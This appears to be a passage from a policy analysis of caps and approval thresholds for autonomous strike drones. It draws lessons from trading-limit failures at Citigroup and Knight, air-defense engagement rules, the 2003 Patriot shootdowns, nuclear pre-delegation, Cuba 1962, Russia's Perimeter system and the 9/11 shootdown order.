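The trader probably clicked so quickly out of habit. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader explained that this kind of pop-up often appeared because of market data problems, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Citigroup's internal auditors had also found that year that managers in the region weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft limits. An alert gives little protection if people see it every day for harmless reasons.

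The staff monitoring the trading didn't catch the error either. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacement didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. As prices fell, the replacement team called other desks and searched the newswires for the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension notices, and that team sent its warning at 9:31, about twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

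### Keeping a limit in force

Even a hard block depends on the threshold people set. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the basket error, during which the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5 percent. On another system, derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a size limit in fourteen months without the required approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that they didn't know they needed it. Commanders could likewise raise a squadron's cap for an offensive and forget to lower it, so a temporary increase should expire automatically.

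Maintenance can also disable a limit without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup staff asked to have certain checks in an order router switched off because another system already did the same job. A software bug then disabled three other controls, including the one that caught duplicate orders. That May, the router began generating about 600 orders per second for a single stock, and it had produced 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup, whose own monitoring raised no alarm because a disabled control was supposed to trigger it.

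Recent reviews suggest that such weaknesses persist. ESMA, the EU markets regulator, found that most investment firms had built these checks into their trading (Mondo Visione, *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls*, 2025). But supervision of the checks had diverged across the EU, and ESMA issued guidance in February 2026 to make it more consistent (ESMA, 2026). The guidance covers hard and soft blocks, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

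Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, studied a sample of ten firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the firms' compliance varied significantly. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists outdated documents, inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of controls among the weaknesses.

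FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, found similar problems. The *Market Access Rule* section of its 2026 oversight report describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels or had no proper process for approving changes during the day and reversing them afterward. Some exempted certain types of order, and others looked at each control system separately without considering the total. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger and having a supervisor review the reasons staff give for releasing orders that set off a soft alert.

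These reviews and enforcement cases overrepresent failures, because regulators rarely write about a typing error that a block has stopped, so they don't show that order limits generally fail. But they do show that firms let some of their limits deteriorate despite strong financial reasons to maintain them and regulators checking on them. An army that keeps its settings secret and seldom tests them under realistic conditions could easily do worse.

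### Where the comparison holds

Knight's and Citigroup's failures happened inside their own software and procedures, so the remedies don't depend on anything specific to markets. An army can connect its count to weapon release, limit the total as well as each drone's share, prevent the people subject to the limit from changing it, and test it after every software update. The comparison is weaker for the effects of blocking an action or failing to block one.

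In markets, not trading is usually safe. A blocked order may cost a firm some profit, so regulators can tell firms to block when in doubt. The same rule is riskier in combat, because a squadron that holds its fire during an attack may lose control of the border.

Even in finance, blocking an order can do damage when it stops only one of two linked orders. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and got one in before the close, but they noticed too late that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. A strike cap could similarly let aircraft take off and then block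 the attack on the radar that threatens them. An approver should therefore accept or refuse linked actions together, before any of them begins.

Traders can also cancel orders or reverse their positions. Citigroup's trader cancelled more than 99 percent of the $189 billion that had reached the trading program, and a firm can resell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a loss. Nobody can undo a strike, so monitoring after the event, which financial firms use as a backstop, can only prevent the next wrong one. The benefit of acting slowly does carry over to military action. If the squadron has to leave twelve minutes between each of five strikes, an officer who recognizes a farm truck in the first video can stop the other four, which she couldn't do if all five landed in the same second.

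Another difference is that the SEC can penalize any broker and an exchange can refuse any member's orders, while opposing armies have no common authority. Order limits can still work without one, because many of them protect the firm that uses them. A capital threshold that worked would have saved Knight most of the $460 million it lost, even if no other broker had one. A state has a similar interest in limiting its own drones' mistakes. It can also copy the exchange's independent checks within its own forces. A brigade headquarters could keep a separate strike count on different software and refuse to pass on further attack orders when the squadron's own count fails.

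Finally, a market order is structured data that names a stock, a quantity and often a price, so software can compare it exactly with a limit. A drone has to work out from a camera image whether it is looking at a tank. Citigroup's error shows that even structured data can be wrong or missing, and battlefield data will be much less reliable. If the software can't calculate a figure that a limit depends on, it should treat the limit as reached and ask for approval.

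One piece of a drone's data, the number of weapons it has released, is as clean as any in a stock order. An army could therefore apply finance's order caps to weapon releases almost unchanged. A cap that applies only to certain targets or places requires the drone to identify them correctly, and order limits offer no model for that.

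## Weapons control status, rules of engagement and engagement authority

Air-defense crews, unlike stock exchanges, have to work out whether a moving object on radar is an enemy, a friend or an airliner, sometimes in less than a minute. They also have decades of experience with machines that can fire by themselves. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis system date from the 1980s and have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

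Armed forces control such weapons through layers of permission, which depend on the kind of target, its location and the level of command. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American manual on air and missile defense, describes these layers. A new edition replaced it in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

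### Hold, tight and free

The weapons control status sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. Under weapons free, a unit may engage anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it to.

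| What the crew knows about the target | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is friendly | No | No | No |
| Nobody has identified it | No | No | Yes |
| It is hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Whether the status permits fire without a specific order*

A crew under weapons tight may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, while a crew under weapons free may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. An airliner with a broken transponder is unidentified, so a crew may shoot it down only under weapons free.

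Each status applies to a stated area and time. A commander can declare weapons free around important government buildings and keep the surrounding region at weapons tight, or set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles. The border squadron's orders would roughly correspond to weapons tight on its own side of the border and weapons hold beyond it.

Air defenders keep weapons control status separate from the warning level. A white warning means an attack is improbable, yellow means one is probable, and red means one is imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs specify that a change of warning should not automatically prescribe a particular action, so a red warning doesn't by itself release any weapons. This is a sensible safeguard against a chain of automatic responses that could turn one drone flight into a battle.

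There are also two orders for stopping. After "cease engagement", units stop firing at a target, but missiles already in flight may continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to stop missiles in flight if they can. A cap needs the same distinction. If the squadron reaches its limit while three of its munitions are still circling in search of targets, someone must have decided beforehand whether those three may attack.

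### Who may identify and who may fire

American doctrine splits the decision to shoot into three authorities. Identification authority is the power to label a contact as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Commit authority is the power to prepare an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track a target. Engagement authority is the power to order fire. One officer may hold all three, but the decision to engage is still separate.

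A joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, can keep engagement authority "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command" while letting junior commanders prepare engagements. Junior units can then get ready quickly without being able to start a fight their superiors don't want.

The level of authority also varies with the target. In the manual's example, the lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, and larger missile units may engage ballistic missiles, but authority over enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. The Joint Chiefs say that authority over ballistic missiles is delegated because there is little time to respond. Shooting down a crewed aircraft is also more likely to kill friendly personnel or provoke retaliation, which is another good reason to keep that decision at a higher level.

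Suppose a missile battery detects an unidentified aircraft near the border, and its commanders have reserved engagement authority. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The officer with identification authority classifies the aircraft from its radio signals, its route and other evidence.
2. The officer with commit authority tells the battery to track and target it.
3. The battery asks its higher headquarters for permission to fire at that particular aircraft.
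4. The holder of engagement authority approves or refuses. This may be the sector commander, the regional commander, the area air defense commander or the joint force commander.
5. If the rules forbid the shot altogether, for instance because the aircraft is across the border, the joint force commander may need to ask the Secretary of Defense for new rules.

The first four steps must fit into the time the aircraft takes to arrive. The fifth probably will not fit, so the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to anticipate which rules they will need and have the changes approved in advance. Approval takes even longer with allies, because each government may have to agree.

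Under centralized control, a battery needs permission for each target. Under decentralized control, it fires on its own judgment within its rules while headquarters watches and intervenes when necessary. These two modes correspond to approval and veto. A third mode, autonomous operation, applies when a unit has lost all contact with headquarters. "Autonomous" here refers to people, and the unit's commander takes full responsibility for firing under the last rules and status received. An isolated crew may therefore still choose new targets, which the Pentagon's 2012 directive did not allow a semi-autonomous weapon to do.

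### How commanders build rules of engagement

Weapons control status operates within the rules of engagement. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules, which cover self-defense and supplemental measures for accomplishing a mission. Commanders use these measures to tailor the rules to an operation, and they can ask the Secretary, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for mission-specific rules. Every level of command may write its own rules, but they must comply with those of senior commanders. A brigade could therefore reduce the squadron's limit from five to three but not raise it to ten.

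Most of these rules permit, forbid or set conditions on a kind of action. The rules for an air campaign may forbid pilots to fire at targets beyond visual range or across an international boundary. Arming orders state when crews may load or arm their munitions. Forces need specific authorization to cross a national border, and the Joint Chiefs apply this requirement to reconnaissance flights and potentially to surface-to-air missiles. The squadron's border rule should cover munitions as well as drones, because otherwise a drone could stay on its own side of the border and fire across it.

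Target lists and casualty estimates work similarly. A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, and a restricted target list names those they may attack only under certain conditions. Commanders can also require a more senior approver for any strike that planners expect to kill more than a set number of civilians. This threshold applies to each strike separately. If it is five expected deaths, a lower-level commander can approve ten strikes with four expected deaths each, for a total of forty expected deaths. If the threshold applied to a running total instead, the second strike would need senior approval.

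Air defenders do use one kind of running total, the number of interceptors they have left. The Joint Chiefs want firing doctrine for ballistic missile defense to set thresholds for this stock and modify procedures once it falls below them. This is close to an action cap, but it is meant to conserve interceptors and has no time window, so a force with full magazines could fire very quickly before reaching a threshold.

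Whichever of these rules apply, commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (a threat of imminent force). The American rules extend this to other US forces nearby and to anyone else named in the mission's rules. The US Air Force cautions that whether self-defense includes defending others depends on a unit's instructions.

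A hostile act is often obvious, but hostile intent requires interpretation. A fighter pilot who turns toward a ship and switches on the targeting radar may be about to attack or may be trying to intimidate the crew. The officer on board the ship judges which from the day's other events, intelligence reports and how such pilots usually behave.

The rules also leave the size of the response to judgment. Forces should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but they may use more force than the attacker did, as long as its nature, duration and scope don't exceed what a decisive response requires. Two forces that obey this rule could still escalate, since each may lawfully reply with more force than it received.

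### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the war involved up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four allied countries. The units' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

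On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's radar detected the Tornado, and its software displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF) and received no answer. The track met all the criteria for a missile, so the crew fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

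The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The minister stressed in Hansard (2004) that no single cause was to blame, and the British inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was the software's target criteria, which were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet. In the terms used for caps, the action class was too broad.

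The battery's crew also saw little of the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. They hadn't loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.

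Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry put this crew's decision time at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the crew would have struggled to consult headquarters over a relayed radio in one minute and would have had no realistic chance of doing so in ten seconds.

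In the second shootdown, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but injured no one, according to the US Army.

Both shootdowns show a weakness in tying authority to the type of target. Under *JP 3-01*, a sector commander normally decides whether to engage an aircraft, while the battery can decide whether to engage a ballistic missile. Software that mislabels an aircraft as a missile therefore also moves the decision down to people with less information. An approval threshold for attacks on aircraft would not have applied in either case unless it also covered objects that might be aircraft.

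An action cap wouldn't have helped much either. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made only eleven engagements in the war, and each shootdown was a single engagement. A cap of one engagement for the whole force might have led to a review between the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns. But crews would have needed permission to engage most of the nine ballistic missiles they stopped, with very little time to get it.

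Two of the Patriot crews' eleven engagements were wrong, an error rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the crews shot down only one for every 20,500 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. The Defense Science Board made the same point with its ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. An army testing the squadron's drones should measure what share of their strikes would hit the wrong target, as well as how often they misidentify a vehicle.

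### The operators' role and the repairs

The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. The protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the Board considered it a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. The Board also blamed the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in many exercises, and the weak connections between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft.

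Patriot crews had gradually become supervisors of software. They formally made the decision to fire, but they had little reason to doubt the software and little practice in doing so. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that the crews' officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify targets, but the crews' training never included this warning. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

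The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army changed equipment, software and tactics. It also tried out a new coordination center in the battalion's command post, which would move the firing decision from two people in a van to a team with a better view. The British inquiry's reviewer asked for an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

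These repairs were slow to take effect. Hawley's team watched soldiers train for a major test of the new software and command arrangements in 2005 and 2006. The training fell short of its goals, and friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still far too common during the test. Army evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system. Hawley still expected new training methods and later versions of the software to bring improvement.

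People with full control also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes the mistake to commanders being overloaded by several threats at once and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. In the Patriot case, though, the mistake came from the automation. Giving an operator the final decision is worthwhile only if she has evidence that doesn't come from the software she is checking.

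### What carries over to a machine

An army could fairly easily store much of this structure as settings in a drone's software, including a weapons control status for each area, separate authorities to prepare and to fire, and a higher approver for more dangerous targets. But US forces generally announce the weapons control status by voice and text chat instead of over the data links between weapons. A drone would need to receive the status as an authenticated data message and have a safe setting to fall back on if no message arrived.

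The people who apply the rules also fill many of the gaps in them. A crew can ask what a confusing order means or notice that a supposed enemy missile is following the usual approach to a friendly airfield. Phrases such as "if time and circumstances permit" assume a trained reader, and they are also hard to translate into code. A lieutenant who loses radio contact still has her training and her knowledge of the situation, while a drone has only its last settings, so the rule for isolated crews shouldn't apply unchanged to machines. This supports the squadron's default of holding fire when no answer comes, although that default gives the enemy a reason to jam the drones.

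Some American officers would rely on human judgment before launch. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, assigning its mission and choosing when and where to use it. He points out that the Pentagon's directive covers developing these weapons in detail but gives limited guidance on using them. He proposes certified planners, limits on types of target and situation, a checklist before each mission and formal investigations of mistakes. He also warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels.

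Careful planning would probably prevent many errors, including some like the overly broad missile criteria of 2003. But the Patriot's designers and commanders also made their choices beforehand, and no check that night caught the resulting mistake. If an error repeats, a cap on autonomous strikes gives someone another chance to notice that the plan was wrong.

Existing limits mostly restrict kinds of action and rarely restrict rates. A crew with engagement authority under weapons free can fire at every unidentified target that appears until its interceptors run low. Commanders may have had less need for rate limits when each engagement required a crew's attention and each launcher held few missiles. Drones that select their own targets remove the first restraint, and cheap munitions weaken the second.

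A simple way to add a rate limit is to switch between the modes of control. The squadron's cap amounts to an automatic switch from decentralized to centralized control after the fifth strike. Officers already know both modes, so only the automatic switch would be new.

However, this would conflict with an established practice. The Joint Chiefs accept that commanders facing many simultaneous attacks may have to fire on less certain identification, at a higher risk of hitting friendly forces, so that fewer enemy weapons get through. A cap would instead tighten control as the number of targets rises. The switch is therefore much easier to justify for strikes on vehicles near a border than for shots at incoming missiles.

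## Authority given in advance for nuclear use and for shooting down airliners

Presidents deciding whether to use nuclear weapons have faced the same shortage of time as missile crews. They responded with pre-delegation, which means authorizing a subordinate in advance to use force if stated conditions arise. Pre-delegation is the closest human precedent for a threshold in software, because leaders have to choose the conditions before they know what the crisis will look like.

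Under pre-delegation, a commander gains authority when specified conditions arise, whereas under a cap the commander loses it. Both require drafters to define the conditions in advance, but a mistake in pre-delegation could start a nuclear war.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower first authorized nuclear weapons for defense against air attack in April 1956 and approved broader guidelines in May 1957. Detailed instructions followed in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). They went to the heads of the Atlantic and European commands and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

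In 1964 the White House adviser McGeorge Bundy summarized the rules for President Lyndon Johnson, who had renewed them almost unchanged. The National Security Archive, a research center in Washington, obtained Bundy's summary.

| Situation | What a commander could do without the president |
|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching the United States, or submarines are about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without trying to consult |
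| Soviet forces attack US forces overseas | Try to consult first. If that fails, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not automatically against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Try to consult first. If that fails, the head of the Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons where Eisenhower thought an explosion would do the least harm. He considered their use against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". But the loosest rule also covered many possible shots, since American war plans included using thousands of nuclear air-defense weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

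None of the published conditions on advance authority sets a numerical limit. The closest is a February 1957 draft that would have limited commanders to "such size and numbers of weapons" as were necessary and required them to report to the president immediately, according to The President and the Bomb's *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*.

Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority to use nuclear weapons might be delegated. Under his 1957 guidelines, it could extend to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958 he was insisting that nobody delegate it to an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

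### What counted as an attack

The August 1958 draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or to major US forces. One of its examples was a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a review of the draft for the White House, notes that this example fits the definition poorly. Lay supposed that the drafters considered a single submarine enough evidence of hostile intent.

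An admiral can handle that mismatch because he understands what the drafters feared, but a program can't. A program that applied the definition would probably ignore the submarine, and one that applied the example would treat a foreign crew that had lost its way as a major assault.

The draft let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay also pointed out that in a Middle Eastern conflict it might belong to a local country. The draft permitted nuclear strikes on all elements of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet-bloc territory. Lay warned that with long-range weapons, defending against an attack could then amount to retaliation.

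Eisenhower tightened the language of the instructions himself. The final version, published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response so that commanders wouldn't use nuclear weapons in minor clashes. But the list included strafing of a "major U.S. force", and for forces overseas it didn't clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks. If a conventional invasion had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons.

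The president relied on the commanders' judgment as much as on the wording of the instructions. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to see them, and he asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet these commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit". Drones receive only the wording of their instructions, without a shared understanding of the intent behind them.

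### When nobody can reach the president

Commanders could act alone only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to the Strategic Air Command, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, also required them to make sure they didn't assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as they could communicate with the president or his successor.

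Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States needed the president's order unless communications had become "impossible". The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* preserves part of the procedure the Atlantic commander received for deciding when communication was impossible. He had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that none of them worked.

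Losing contact therefore both allowed the commander to act alone and served as evidence of the attack he would be answering. That evidence is weak if contact is often lost for other reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the Pentagon, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. If there were one outage a day and a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack each year, only about one outage in 36,500 would coincide with an attack.

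The Atlantic commander's search for other channels was a sensible protection against this. Eisenhower also insisted that a commander know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States. Censors removed too much of the instructions for us to tell how strictly the commander had to apply both requirements together. The border squadron already holds fire by default when it loses contact, but it could copy Eisenhower's automatic expiry, so that any emergency increase in its cap ended once its link to headquarters returned.

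### Secrecy

In January 1961 Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force. Two years later his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet McNamara recommended in March 1964 that Johnson renew the instructions.

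That autumn the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson never corrected the record, so voters could not judge a policy under which a nuclear war could have started without a further order from the president.

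In 1968, the instructions still required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, called the policy "dangerous." In October, Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and he approved it the next day. The new instructions allowed commanders to make a limited response against the appropriate country and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

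The instructions were kept secret partly because Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared in 1958 that allied governments might restrict the weapons or expel American forces if they found out. But the secrecy also meant that very few people could criticize the instructions. A program would have carried out an order to destroy China over a Soviet accident, which a human commander might have refused. Coded thresholds therefore need regular review by people who didn't write them, even if the numbers stay secret.

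### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union used three levels of authority when it secretly deployed nuclear forces to Cuba under General Issa Pliyev. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), a signed order dated September 8, allowed missiles aimed at the United States to be fired only on a signal from Moscow, but let Pliyev decide when to use air defenses. The level between these two covered 98 tactical nuclear warheads for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and bombers, by the count of the National Security Archive (2013).

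Historians disagree about who could order the use of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky considered an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use them against an American invasion. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) reports that the order would have applied only if Pliyev had lost contact with Moscow and every other means of defense had proved insufficient. Malinovsky never signed it. However, General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, revealed the draft at a 1992 conference in Havana and maintained that commanders had received the same authority orally. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the decision was solely Pliyev's.

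Kramer argues that Pliyev never had such authority during the crisis. On October 26 Pliyev asked for permission to prepare tactical missiles for launch if an invasion came, and Moscow refused. His request suggests that he lacked the authority by then, but he could have received it orally in the summer and lost it on October 22, when Malinovsky ordered him to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads. In a cable of October 27, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev that Moscow "categorically" confirmed the ban. The word "confirm" implies an earlier prohibition, and repeating it suggests that Moscow wasn't sure its officers would obey.

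By late October, Moscow formally had control of the weapons. But they had no technical locks, and the Archive's historians think Soviet forces would very probably have used them against an American landing. American intelligence hadn't detected the tactical warheads, so the threat of their use couldn't deter a landing, and US troops could have crossed a nuclear threshold without knowing it existed.

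Moscow had left the most discretion to the air defenses, and they fired the only fatal shot of the crisis. On October 27 they shot down an American U-2 spy plane, although according to Kramer the rules of engagement allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Nobody in Moscow was sure at first what had happened, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrongly thought Fidel Castro had given the order.

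Four Soviet submarines also carried nuclear torpedoes. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that their captains had unreliable communications and failing equipment, and may have considered using tactical nuclear weapons more than once. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an officer's recollection that one captain, Valentin Savitsky, angrily declared that his crew would die but sink all the American ships around them. He then consulted two other officers and surfaced. This is one man's memory, so it is weak evidence of how close the crew came to firing. But seeking approval from colleagues who shared the danger, with no link to Moscow, may have been an important safeguard.

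### Perimeter

Russia's rocket forces normally need codes from at least two of three briefcases before they may use nuclear weapons. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each hold one. Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a backup system that can trigger a retaliatory strike if the usual command system is destroyed. It launches rockets that transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles.

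Little else about it is certain, including when it entered service. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites the Defense Ministry's date of 1986, and the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* gives 1983. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives 1985, relying on a magazine interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces.

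The main dispute about Dead Hand is how much of the launch decision is automated. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, and identifies a false alarm in such a system as one way an accidental nuclear war could start. Experts long agreed that Dead Hand was fully automatic, but that is now in doubt, according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*.

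A page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, gives the most detailed sequence, which no official source confirms:

1. The system looks for signs that a nuclear attack has occurred.
2. If it finds them, it checks whether any links to the General Staff still work.
3. If they do, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

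In this version, software decides who has the authority and a person decides whether to use it. The software also checks for an attack before it checks for silence, which is safer than inferring an attack from silence. But the officer in the bunker would be under terrible pressure and have little evidence beyond the system's own. If RAND's description is right, nobody makes the final decision, a situation several nuclear powers have since promised to avoid.

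Ryabikhin reports that designers of the Soviet missile warning satellites first planned a visual channel through which an operator could assess a launch, then removed it. They argued, reasonably, that top specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be emotional. Savitsky's outburst supports the concern about emotion. But the specialists had to decide years in advance what an attack would look like, and a natural event they hadn't foreseen could cause the same error in every copy of their algorithm at once. Operators could still argue for blocking a warning, which was a useful check as long as they had time.

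### The shootdown order of September 11

On September 11, 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked airliners moved too slowly. American officers had understood that only the president or the defense secretary could give such an order (see *The 9/11 Commission Report*, 2004).

Between 10:10 and 10:15 that morning, a military aide in the White House shelter asked Vice President Dick Cheney for authority to engage an aircraft about 80 miles away. Cheney gave it, and later told the Commission that the president had approved such orders in an earlier call. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Officials were following its projected path rather than a radar return.

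At 10:31 the general commanding the continental air-defense region had his staff send the shootdown authority to the regional sectors. At the sector responsible for New York and Washington, the mission commander and the senior weapons director didn't pass it on to their pilots, because they were unsure how the pilots would or should act on it. Leaders in Washington thought the fighters overhead had orders to destroy hostile airliners, but the pilots had orders only to identify them.

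Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, at 10:38, at the request of the Secret Service and outside the military chain of command. Their weapons-free orders left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Neither the president nor the vice president knew about these fighters. Two groups of armed aircraft were therefore flying over Washington under different rules.

*The New York Times* reported on September 27 that President George W. Bush had authorized two Air Force generals to order the destruction of a threatening airliner as a last resort, when there was no time to reach him or other senior leaders. This removed the delay in reaching those leaders, but it didn't address the confusion lower in the chain of command, where the sector's officers had received a valid order and couldn't turn it into instructions for a pilot. Software given a general authorization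 to fire won't hesitate as they did. Their hesitation could have allowed another attack if another hijacked plane had been on its way, but it may also have prevented the shooting down of one of the many innocent aircraft still trying to land.

### Two German judgments

A 2005 German aviation security law also gave authority in advance. It let the defense minister order an aircraft destroyed if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006.

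One ground was the division of powers. The judges read the constitution at that time as barring the armed forces from using specifically military weapons when helping the states deal with a disaster, a reading the court partly abandoned in 2012. The other ground, which still stands, was human dignity and the right to life. Passengers and crew are victims of the hijackers, and a state that kills them to save others violates both by treating them as mere objects.

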